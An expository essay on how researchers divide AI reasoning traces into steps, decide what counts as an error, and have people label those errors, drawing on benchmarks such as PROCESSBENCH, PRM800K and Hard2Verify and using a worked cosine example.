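# Measuring errors in the reasoning steps of AI systems

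## What a reasoning step is and what makes one wrong

A language model is a computer program, used in chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, that continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When given a problem, it often writes out some working before it gives a result. The working is called its reasoning trace, or trace, and the result, such as a number, a choice among options, or a recommendation, is called its final answer. To assess the working, researchers split the trace into pieces, called steps, and judge each one by itself.

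Writing out its working can help a model solve a problem. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that the usual kinds of model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through the network. A model can take more steps on a harder problem by writing down partial results and reading them back. This also carries mistakes forward, because the model continues from everything it has already written. A trace can be prose, a short program, or a log of the model's calls to outside tools.

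A trace has no fixed boundaries between steps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they built *PROCESSBENCH*, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts marked the earliest error. Blank lines were an unreliable guide to where steps ended, because some models used so many that the pieces were too short to hold a complete thought, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. The team therefore removed the line breaks and had another language model insert new ones, discarding any solution whose final answer changed in the process. The solutions then averaged between five and nine steps, depending on the difficulty of the problems. Dividing them differently would have produced different steps, and a paragraph with three good inferences and one bad one still counts as a single wrong step.

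### Why a right answer is weak evidence about the steps

Most tests of AI reasoning score only the final answer, not the steps. They report the share of final answers that match the reference answer, which the dataset gives as correct. This method is easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute, but it can give credit to a reasoning trace that contains errors.

Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. The result, 1/4, is correct. The same method also turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong because 13/34 is about 0.38. A teacher who saw only the first result would not know that the method was wrong.

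Models can also reach the right answer without sound reasoning. They may have seen the question in training and reproduce the answer, or an association between words may be enough. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from a common-sense test, which asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to go where the people were. One of the options is "populated areas", and a model can pick it from the link between "people" and "populated", without any chain of inference. If the model writes out an argument before giving that answer, the correct answer is no evidence that the argument is sound.

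A correct final answer is still some evidence that much of the reasoning was correct, because a model would rarely reach, say, a ten-digit number by luck. But it is evidence about the trace as a whole and doesn't show that any particular step is correct. The experts who read the *PROCESSBENCH* solutions found some with correct answers but wrong steps in all four of its problem sets.

If a trace starts from true statements and every step follows, its answer must be true. An answer marked wrong therefore means that the trace started from a false statement, that a step doesn't follow, or that the reference answer is mistaken. Zheng and colleagues found some solutions with a wrong final answer in which the experts saw no error. These were fewer than 1% of cases, mostly at Olympiad level, and the team discarded them. A wrong answer doesn't show where the error is, which anyone who wants to repair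 a model, teach from its solutions or let it act on its intermediate results needs to know.

A trace can be free of errors and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues therefore separate a trace's validity (whether its reasoning is sound) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects the information the model relied on). They test faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. They cite earlier experiments in which some answers stayed the same after substantial edits to the stated reasoning. An error in a trace is an error in the text, and it takes separate evidence to show that the model's computation contains the same error.

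### Four questions about a step

Researchers have used the word "wrong" loosely when describing reasoning steps. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the field in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* and found its practices "highly inconsistent". They sorted the criteria in use into four categories: factuality (whether the step is true to the information given), validity (whether it follows logically), coherence (whether the things it relies on are already in place) and utility (whether it helps to reach the answer).

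Suppose the problem is to find how much change Maya gets when she buys four pens at 3 euros each and pays with a 20-euro note. The answer is 8 euros. If a trace contains the step "a pen costs 2 euros, so four pens cost 8", the step fails on factuality because the price differs from the one in the problem, although the total follows from the step's price. In the step "a pen costs 3 euros, so four pens cost 14", the price is right but the total does not follow from it.

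Coherence is harder to define because researchers have not agreed how much a trace may leave out before the omission counts against it. If the trace opens with "the change is 20 − 12 = 8 euros", that step is true and follows from the problem, but the trace has not yet shown where the 12 came from. Most readers will fill in 4 × 3 without noticing, but in an Olympiad-level proof the missing piece may be most of the work.

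Finally, "20 euros is 2,000 cents" is true and well supported, and fails only on utility, because it doesn't help work out Maya's change. Conversely, an invalid step can lead to the right answer, as when someone reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. Scoring steps by how often they lead to right answers will give this one a high score.

The survey's first criterion is factuality in the published version but was groundedness in an earlier one, and the two words differ slightly in meaning. If a logic puzzle stipulates that all toasters are made of gold, a step that repeats this is grounded in the puzzle but false in the real world. The difference doesn't matter for most mathematics problems, but it does for questions that draw on general knowledge, where somebody has to decide what counts as given.

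### Validity and truth

Logicians have defined validity more exactly than the other three criteria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls an argument valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. In other words, the premises entail the conclusion. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if all of those statements are false. In the encyclopedia's example, every toaster is made of gold and everything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. An argument can also be invalid when all its statements are true. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the argument that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. These statements were all true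 while he was pope, but the conclusion does not follow, because a gardener could also live at the Vatican. A checker who asks only whether each statement is correct will misjudge the validity of both arguments, rejecting the one about toasters and accepting the one about the pope.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, a 2025 paper, extends the idea from single arguments to whole traces. It divides the statements in a trace into base claims, which the task supplies and the evaluator assumes are true, and derived claims, which the model adds. A trace is "hard-sound" if every derived claim is entailed, with certainty, by the claims before it. Because the evaluator assumes the base claims are true, only entailment needs checking. The paper acknowledges that models' traces often fall short of this standard, and that a strict pass or fail does not measure how far short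 they fall.

Researchers in language processing often use a weaker notion of entailment, in which one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. This suits everyday reasoning better, but it allows steps that are merely probable, which are not acceptable in a proof.

Even under the strict test, counting every failed step as an invalid inference would give too high a count. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) checks each derivation step against the premises that its human author cited. The step and its premises are written as formulas of first-order logic, a formal language for statements built from words such as "all", "some" and "not", and the step passes if the cited formulas entail its own. A step may fail because the person reasoned badly, but also because they left out a relevant premise or because the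 formula does not match the English sentence. For example, "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" fails on form alone because it relies on the premise that no bachelor is married, which hardly anyone would bother to write down. A derivation can also establish its target even when one of its steps fails.

### Bad inferences and bad premises

Suppose the trace about Maya reads: "four pens cost 14 euros; so the change is 6 euros." Both statements are false, but only the first contains a mistake. The second follows from the first, because 20 minus 14 is 6.

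Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) make this distinction precise in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. They define the premises of a step as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, meaning that the step can't be verified if any member is removed. The remark about 2,000 cents would not be a premise of the 6 euros, wherever it appeared in the trace. A step has a native error if the fault is in the step itself, such as a miscalculation or a logical inconsistency. It has an accumulation error if it is logically valid but at least one of its premises is incorrect. It is correct only if it is free of errors and its premises are also correct.

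One reason to check a step against only the premises it uses is that, in classical logic, contradictory statements entail everything. Once a trace contains a contradiction, a test of whether a step follows from all the text before it will pass any step. Restricting the test to the few statements a step uses does not eliminate the problem, but it stops one bad line from making every later step pass.

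A false premise can come from a mistake about the input as well as from a faulty calculation. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, describes a trace in which one step reports a dog's bark that is not on the recording and a later step uses the bark to choose an answer. The benchmark attributes the later step's fault to the bark and does not class it as a pure reasoning error. Some steps bring in a fact and draw an inference in the same sentence. For those, *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) judges the logic and the facts separately, assuming the outside facts are correct when judging the logic and the logic is correct when judging the facts.

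### A worked example: the cosine solution

One solution that Zheng and colleagues print in full shows most of these distinctions at once. The problem is to find the integer n, between 0 and 180, for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution came from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model far behind today's best, and its mistake is one that a reader can check by hand. It has five steps, numbered from 0:

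- Step 0: the cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: the cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: the cosine is an even function, meaning that cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: n = 28.

The experts marked step 2 as the earliest error, and testing one angle is enough to show that the step is wrong. In the paper's first version, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) print a critique by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which tries 30°. The cosine of 30° is √3/2, but the cosine of 180° − 30° = 150° is −√3/2. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Step 2 leaves out the minus sign, so its equation is true only when the cosine is zero, such as at 90° and 270°.

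Step 2 makes an invalid inference from a true premise. The graph of the cosine is symmetric about the line at 180°, but reflection in that line sends θ to 360° − θ, not to 180° − θ, so the formula does not follow from the symmetry.

The correct formula, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), solves the problem in one more line. It gives cos 208° = cos 152°, and 152 is in the required range. The cosine falls steadily from 1 to −1 between 0° and 180°, so it takes each value once and n = 152 is the only answer. A rough check would have shown that 28 is wrong, because cos 568° is about −0.88 and cos 28° is about +0.88.

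Step 3 is true regardless of the error in step 2, because cosine is an even function and so cos(−28°) equals cos 28°. Step 4 is false, but it follows from the earlier steps, since 28 would be the answer if cos 568° were equal to cos 28°. Whether step 4 counts as a second error or as a correct inference from a false premise depends on the marking rules.

With 630° in place of 568°, the same method starts by subtracting 360° to get 270°. The false identity turns that into −90°, and because cosine is even, the solution ends with n = 90. This answer is correct, since the cosine is zero at both 630° and 90°. Scoring only final answers would fail the model on 568° and pass it on 630°, even though step 2 uses the same false identity both times.

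## Deciding what will count as an error

Two readers can agree about every line of the cosine solution and still report different error rates, because the rate also depends on how they divide the text and which lines they count. Researchers have to choose these conventions before they mark anything, and their choices have differed between studies.

### Where a step begins and ends

*TRACES* (2026) lists the methods used to divide a trace into steps and reports that the most common is apparently to cut at every blank line. It adds that the field has no agreed definition of a step. Cutting at blank lines is easy, and anyone can repeat it exactly. It also has a precedent in PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of about 800,000 human judgements on steps, which used line breaks as boundaries. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites that precedent but acknowledges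 that researchers have seldom tested whether these are the right places to cut.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) partly tests whether to split reasoning by paragraph or by sentence. It sorts pieces of reasoning by the kind of thinking they contain, and 82% of paragraphs contained only one kind. Splitting 100 of the traces by sentence raised that share, but it also raised the average number of pieces per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. Anyone counting errors would then have 63% more pieces to mark, and would divide the number of errors by a much larger total.

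Models also use blank lines differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied one blank-line rule to four models, and the share of traces it had to exclude ranged from 0% to 14%. Differences in step error rate between models can therefore partly reflect how they lay out their text. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses a narrower rule, cutting only where the blank line follows the end of a sentence, so that a formula or code set on its own line is less likely to become a step.

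The alternative is to have a language model divide the trace into steps. *StepWiser* (2025) instructs the model to give each step one objective, and to start a new step when the solver moves, say, from solving for a variable to checking the answer. *AbductionBench* (2026) keeps the trace's own numbering if it has any and otherwise asks for one inference per step. These rules come closer to what people mean by a step, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that a model may divide the same trace differently on a second attempt, and may change the trace's wording.

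Reformatting rarely changes a solution's wording, but when it does, it can remove an error the study is meant to count. Zheng and colleagues found changes in fewer than 0.5% of the solutions they reformatted for *PROCESSBENCH*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a rate below 1% for *LSR-Ben*, a similar benchmark for science and logic. Both teams discarded solutions whose final answer changed, but this would miss cases where the model corrected an error partway through and left the answer the same. Comparing the original and reformatted texts character by character, ignoring spaces, would catch these cases.

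Very long traces need to be divided into coarser pieces for people to read them. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built the DeltaBench dataset from traces averaging 4,418 tokens. They split each trace at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each a separate subtask. Traces had 16 sections on average. A section counts as wrong if it contains one bad line, but the annotators also noted the step at which the error began.

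Some researchers avoid the problem by asking models to divide their solutions into steps. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) told models to put tags around each step of their Olympiad proofs. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of physics problems, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked for numbered steps with one logical operation in each. Everyone then refers to the same steps. But the text is a solution laid out for a marker, and it may differ from what the model would write if nobody had asked for steps.

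### What to do after the first error

Zheng and colleagues marked only the first error in each trace because they thought the correctness of later steps was too debatable to label. For example, if a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Sun and colleagues adopted the same rule for the same reason. This rule reduces the annotators' work, but it discards any information from the rest of the trace, including later mistakes unrelated to the first.

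Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, even when its own reasoning is correct. In an example from their instructions to annotators, the first step claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and the second adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as wrong. They took the idea from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be right throughout to earn full points. The rule suits anyone who plans to use the intermediate results, since a false result is no more useful to them when it has been correctly derived.

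Strict marking requires someone to decide which later steps depend on the mistake. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of proofs with step labels from formal proof software. It avoids that decision by labelling every step after the first failure as wrong, even if the step is true and doesn't depend on the failure.

School examiners often give credit for an "error carried forward", accepting a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. This method counts mistakes instead of their consequences, so one slip at the start of a forty-line calculation counts as one error, not forty. That makes it the natural choice for measuring how often a model reasons badly, but it takes more work because the marker must know what each step relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues label native and accumulation errors separately, a practice worth copying because a reader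 can count the native errors alone for a carried-forward rate or add the two for a strict one. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) keeps similar information by labelling premises and conclusions separately, with a category for a correct conclusion from false premises.

When a task supplies documents, steps can instead be checked against them. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) checks every step this way and passes it if the documents support its claims directly or if its claims follow from them. A valid deduction from an invented fact therefore fails, much as it would under strict marking, but nobody has to trace the invented fact back to an earlier step.

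### Whether a true step can be wrong

A reasoning step may be true but unjustified. Yeadon and colleagues do not count unsupported but plausible claims or omitted derivations as errors. If an omission leads to a false statement, they count the false statement as the error. Zheng and colleagues are slightly stricter and count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution.

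Pandit and colleagues require each step to be sufficiently supported as well as correct, and they list an "unfounded logical leap" among the faults. A remark such as "Case 2 follows by a similar argument" is not automatically wrong, but the annotator has to check that the earlier argument applies to Case 2. If a proof never mentions a case, there is no text to mark, so Pandit and colleagues assign the error to the step that states the incomplete result, or to the last step if the proof as a whole has missed a case.

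Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark the first unjustified step, which can be a true statement. In one of their examples, the theorem concerns 1,985 numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents. One step claims that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. This is true, because as long as more than 512 numbers remain unpaired, two of them must match. But the formal check failed at this step, and the dataset labels it an unjustified assumption and marks every later step wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. The step would not count as an error under the physics study's rule.

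I think it is fair to expect more of a proof than of a calculation.

A proof that only asserts its hardest claim proves very little, even if the claim is true. The physics questions, by contrast, had definite answers, and the annotators were looking for false physics. The demanding rule, which counts unsupported steps as errors, is hard to apply because nobody has fixed how much support is enough, and a specialist needs less than a student. The lenient rule counts only false steps, and whether a step is false usually has a definite answer. But under this rule a model can skip the difficult part of a problem with a plausible assertion, and no error is counted if the assertion happens to be right.

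### Exploration and repaired mistakes

Models that produce long traces often try an approach, drop it and go back. Yeadon and colleagues don't count this as an error in itself. A model can correctly apply conservation of energy and then abandon the approach, but applying it incorrectly is an error, even if the trace later corrects the mistake or never uses the result. They adopted this rule after a pilot in which exploratory reasoning caused more disagreement than anything else the annotators discussed.

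*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels that also show whether a solution recovers from a mistake. A step that builds on a mistake is labelled wrong ("error propagation"), while a step that corrects the mistake, or starts afresh without error, is labelled right ("error cessation"). They argue that a judge learns nothing about recovery from training data that stop at the first error. To test this, they gave three process reward models two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. The best model accepted 98% of the solutions without errors and 88% of those with an error that was later corrected. The worst accepted 79% and 27%.

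That result depends on the rule as well as the judges. A solution with a repaired mistake still contains a false step, so a judge that rejected it would be correct under the physics study's rule.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes, as an untested concept, removing anything later retracted in the trace and judging only the derivation that remains. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) instead labels errors sentence by sentence, including those later corrected in the trace, which it says DeltaBench leaves out. Removing retracted material suits a reader who wants to know whether the final argument holds up. Someone who acts on a model's intermediate claims needs corrected errors counted too, because the correction may come too late. Labeling these errors separately as "wrong, later corrected" would serve both readers.

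### Whether to record the kind of error

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators examples of mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, but didn't ask them to record which kind they had found, because they considered classifying the errors intractable. Yeadon and colleagues tried recording the type of error in their pilot. Two categories accounted for 74.5% of the 98 judgements, and the team dropped the field.

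Sorting errors by type is still useful because a model that lacks facts needs a different remedy from one that miscalculates. Lists of error types vary by subject.

| Study | Material | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Science and logic | Outside knowledge, facts given in the problem, computation, logic, other |
| He and colleagues | Long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning | 8 broad and 23 specific kinds, including errors of understanding, reasoning, reflection and summary |
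| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Proofs | Unjustified assumption, invalid bound, wrong construction, missing case or condition, false identity, faulty divisibility reasoning; four more for faults in the formal version |
| Pham and colleagues | Questions about supplied text | Inference: reversed reasoning, misread argument, broken rule, overreaching claim. Evidence: unsupported claim, contradiction, confusion, neglected evidence |

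Pham and colleagues derived their list from data. A language model wrote free-form criticisms of more than 30,000 steps, software grouped most of the criticisms into 138 clusters, and the researchers merged the clusters by hand into eight categories. Such a list should fit the failures that models produce, but it can only contain faults that the criticising model identified.

Step 2 of the cosine solution shows why errors are hard to classify. Its formula, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), counts as a false identity under the proof list. Under the list for science and logic, it could be an error of outside knowledge, because the formula is wrong, or an error of logic, because it does not follow from the symmetry cited in the step. Annotators need to know which label takes priority or be allowed to give both.

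### The cosine solution under each rule

Step 2 is an error under every rule. The rules give different results for step 3, which is true on its own, and step 4, which is false but follows from the earlier steps. The table gives the error rate for the steps as written, then with step 2 split into its formula and the line that applies it, and then with step 0 split into the statement that the cosine repeats and the equation expressing it.

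| Treatment of later steps | Wrong steps as written | Rate as written | Step 2 split | Step 0 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 2 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Carried-forward marking | 2 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Strict marking | 2, 4 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| All marked wrong | 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

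The error rate for the same text ranges from 17% to 67%, depending on how it is split into steps and marked. Splitting step 2 adds a line that applies a false formula correctly. Strict marking counts this line as wrong, which raises the rate, while carried-forward marking counts it as right, which lowers the rate. It is also debatable whether strict marking should count step 3 as an error. Step 3 is true regardless of the earlier steps, but the solution only considers −28° because of step 2. Pandit and colleagues tell annotators to reject a step "based in any way" on an earlier mistake. Read broadly, that instruction covers step 3 and makes the strict rate 60%.

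Step 2 is an error under every rule on justification, because its formula is false. The rules would differ on a solution that replaced steps 2 and 3 with the unexplained statement that cos 208° = cos 152° and ended with n = 152. All four steps of that solution are true and its answer is right, so it has no errors under the physics study's rule. A marker who requires a reason for the new equation, and rejects everything after it, would count two of the four steps as wrong.

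Suppose instead that the original continues with a sixth step: cos 28° is positive and cos 568° is negative, so step 2 was wrong, and the correct formula gives n = 152. Yeadon and colleagues would still mark step 2 as the first error. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, the new step is right and two or three of the six steps are wrong, again depending on step 3. If the marker removes the retracted steps, only steps 0, 1 and the new one remain, and the error rate is zero.

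### Comparing rates from different studies

Published figures are ambiguous in the same way. Pandit and colleagues report that 780 of 1,860 steps, or 42%, were wrong under strict marking. Their percentages imply that 158 of the 200 proofs contained an error. The first wrong step in each of those proofs cannot have inherited its error from an earlier step, so at least 158 steps, or 8.5%, contained a mistake of their own. From these totals, the carried-forward rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 42%. If another study reported 20% under carried-forward marking, a reader could not tell whether the reasoning it examined was better or worse than this.

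The scores of automatic judges also depend on what counts as an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one model on their own labels and an identical one on PRM800K. The model trained on their labels scored higher on four of five benchmarks but lower on *PROCESSBENCH*, with 74.9 out of 100 against 83.0. They attribute most of the gap to the rule on justification, which would lead their judge to object earlier than the human experts did. In a related training run, the number of objections before the experts' first error rose from 158 to 236 to 379 at successive checkpoints. This fits their explanation, but they have not checked whether the steps that drew early objections were unjustified.

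PRMBench posed another conflict because its standard score treats only the erroneous steps themselves as wrong. A judge instructed to reject every step after the first error would lose points for following its instructions, so the researchers scored only whether the judge found the first error.

Converting one study's rate into another's generally means going back to the traces and marking them again. A report can spare its readers some of that work by stating:

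- who or what divided the traces, by what rule, and how many steps resulted on average;
- whether the division changed any of the wording;
- how the markers treated steps after the first error, and what they took dependence on an error to mean;
- whether a true but unsupported step is wrong, and which step takes the blame for an omission;
- whether false claims made during exploration count, and whether a later repair cancels them;
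- which error types the markers could choose from, and whether a step could have more than one;
- which steps are in the total that the rate divides by.

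## Having people label the steps

In most studies, researchers settle their marking rules and then choose labelers who can follow the reasoning, test the instructions on a small sample, have several people label each trace independently, and resolve any disagreements. Studies differ most in how they resolve disagreements, which affects which traces end up in the data.

### From PRM800K to Hard2Verify

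The best-known early effort is PRM800K, which OpenAI described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with only computations that were easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. Taken literally, this rule makes a correct step negative if its calculation is too long to check easily, so a count of negative labels may overstate the number of errors.

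In the first phase of the project, labellers built each solution with the model one step at a time, and could write a step themselves if every step the model offered was negative. The model often made reasonable remarks that led nowhere, or made so many mistakes that it needed constant supervision. For the second phase, OpenAI generated whole solutions beforehand and had the labellers stop at the first negative step.

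Zheng and colleagues also had annotators stop at the first error, but they assigned at least three to each solution. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. If the first three did not all agree, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same answer. The team discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, and it lost about 30% of its solutions overall.

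The published agreement figures cover only the retained solutions. The first three annotators were unanimous on about 66% of these, or about 46% of all the solutions they read. Agreement was much higher on solutions without errors. On the hardest problem set, the first three agreed on 80% of the retained solutions without errors and 48% of those with an error.

Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the errors that are hardest to locate. The remaining solutions are therefore easier for an automatic judge to assess than a fresh batch of traces would be. If faulty solutions are discarded more often than sound ones, an error rate computed from the remainder will also be too low.

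Sun and colleagues discarded only about 15% of their solutions. They kept a solution if at least two of its three annotators gave the same answer after discussion. When the answers differed, each annotator saw the others' choices and reasons, and could accept or rebut them. If they still disagreed, there was a second round. By the end, all three agreed on between 72% and 92% of the retained solutions, depending on the subject. These figures aren't comparable with the 66% above, because annotators who have read one another's reasons are no longer giving independent opinions. Discussion can correct a careless reading, but it can also favor the most stubborn annotator.

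Pandit and colleagues had every step of their Olympiad-level solutions labelled, which took far more work. They labelled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators, and revised the instructions in response. Fifty-two annotators worked on the project, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. After the first labelling, each solution went through three rounds of review. Labelling took an average of 90 minutes per solution and reviewing took 63, which comes to 510 hours for 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. The annotators could use mathematical software, the internet and language models, so the labels may not be wholly independent of the kind of system they are used to test.

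### How often experts agree

In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, the lead author labelled nine physics traces as worked examples and recorded a training video, and six annotators then independently labelled 18 more traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step.

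Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised that figure to 64.3%, but part of the gain is due to chance. In a ten-step trace, two people choosing at random would pick the same step 10% of the time and come within one step of each other 28% of the time.

The team dropped the question about error types. It also dropped a question about the coherence of each trace, because 92.2% of the ratings were the same.

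In the main study, few traces had more than one human annotator, and 63 of the 237 had none. The team got a second opinion from a debate between two language models. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each trace, GPT-5.5 challenged the label, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the trace separately, and Claude then read all of this and gave a final verdict. When the human annotators and the AI debate both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time.

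The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which arm had proposed which label. This decided 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 for traces with a right answer but a faulty step. One person therefore decided two-thirds of the labels for the traces where a step label adds most to what the final answer already shows.

Whether 51.4% is a good result depends on how often guesses would match. If each arm had picked a step at random, the rate would have been 15.1%. The usual correction subtracts this from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest difference that was possible:

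(0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) = 0.363 / 0.849 ≈ 0.43

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. The 15.1% assumes that a guesser is equally likely to pick any step. If both arms favour the same part of a trace, more of their matches are due to chance and the corrected figure should be lower than 0.43.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance on labels such as "right" and "wrong". It estimates chance agreement from how often each person uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 steps, each marks 10 of them wrong, and they agree on 90 steps. If they had labeled at random at those rates, both would have said "right" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "wrong" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. If each had marked half of the steps wrong, chance agreement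 would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Most steps in a good trace are right, so raw agreement on single steps can be high even when the annotators rarely agree on which ones are wrong.

The two arms of the physics study agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a trace contained an error. If each arm found errors in about 45% of traces, as in the final labels, their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58.

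### What makes a task easier to label

Pham and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faithful to the supplied documents, and 0.75 on the kind of error. They chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, and their four annotators held bachelor's degrees, so neither easy traces nor better qualifications explain these scores.

The task was easier in other ways. The annotators only had to decide whether the source text on their screen supported each step, whereas the physicists had to know the physics. The traces averaged fewer than five steps, and annotators could reject an unsuitable trace before labelling it. They also answered yes or no for each step, so a disagreement about one step didn't affect their agreement on the others. When people look for the first error instead, a disagreement about one step can change the whole answer.

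That last difference is large enough to matter. If annotators mark about 40% of steps as unfaithful, roughly the average across the four datasets, a kappa of 0.82 means that two annotators agree on about 91% of steps. They would then agree on every step of a five-step trace only about 64% of the time, assuming that a disagreement on one step doesn't make another more likely.

Agreement is higher still when people don't have to mark individual steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, had three experts judge whether the reasoning behind an answer to a coding task was correct as a whole. Before any discussion, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more people, was 0.91 on one dataset and 0.95 on another. The experts had to settle only about 4% of cases afterwards. They had written the guidelines together, which probably helped.

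Usefulness seems to be much harder to judge than correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of models that search for documents before they answer, used one language model to label steps and a stronger one to audit the labels. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where they judged whether a passage offered "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, so the 0.12 is a rough figure.

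### Showing annotators the answer

OpenAI gave its PRM800K labellers the correct final answers, but not worked solutions, because an answer can help people notice that they have misunderstood a problem. Zheng and colleagues supplied reference solutions too, after feedback from their annotators. Even people with doctoral training hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which made their labelling slower and less accurate. The annotators were still told to check every step. Pandit and colleagues did the same and added that a valid proof might not resemble the official one, a warning that could keep annotators from mistaking an unfamiliar method for a wrong one.

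Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, and judged the reference answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them. They dropped some other questions because more than one answer was defensible. One of these, about metal fatigue, required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard. An annotator who trusts a wrong reference answer may search for an error in a sound trace and mark a correct step as wrong.

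Giving annotators a correct reference answer can also make them miss errors, because they have less reason to suspect the middle of a trace that ends with the right result. Yeadon and colleagues had the reference answers when they settled their labels, and they acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors in such traces easier to miss. Their experiments show that a supplied answer strongly sways automatic judges, but they did not test people in the same way. Annotators could reduce this risk by committing to a label before they see the answer, then recording any change they make afterwards.

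### Refereeing research proofs

Few people are qualified to check any given proof in research mathematics, and labelling every step would take them a long time. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished research problems, instead has referees judge whole proofs, much as a journal does. In June 2026, 30 referees graded 39 AI-written proofs for the project (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

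The people who wrote the problems suggested the referees. Each proof went to two or three referees under a random animal name, so they did not know which system had written it. They could ask one another mathematical questions, but each had to reach their own verdict of essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An editorial board then decided on one verdict for each proof.

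A proof passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether an error needed only a minor revision, the editors asked them whether they would trust another specialist to fix it without review. If so, the revision was minor. This test is more lenient than asking whether any step is wrong, since a proof can pass with an error in it.

Referees still disagreed. One thought a proof in computability theory needed minor revisions, while another called it essentially flawless. A referee of a geometry proof questioned a step that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some textbooks. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that some proofs were so borderline that the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten.

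Even without step labels, the work took a lot of time. Assuming eight-hour days, the referees spent a combined 480 hours over their two-day meeting. That is about 12 hours per proof, nearly five times what Pandit and colleagues needed for an Olympiad-level solution.

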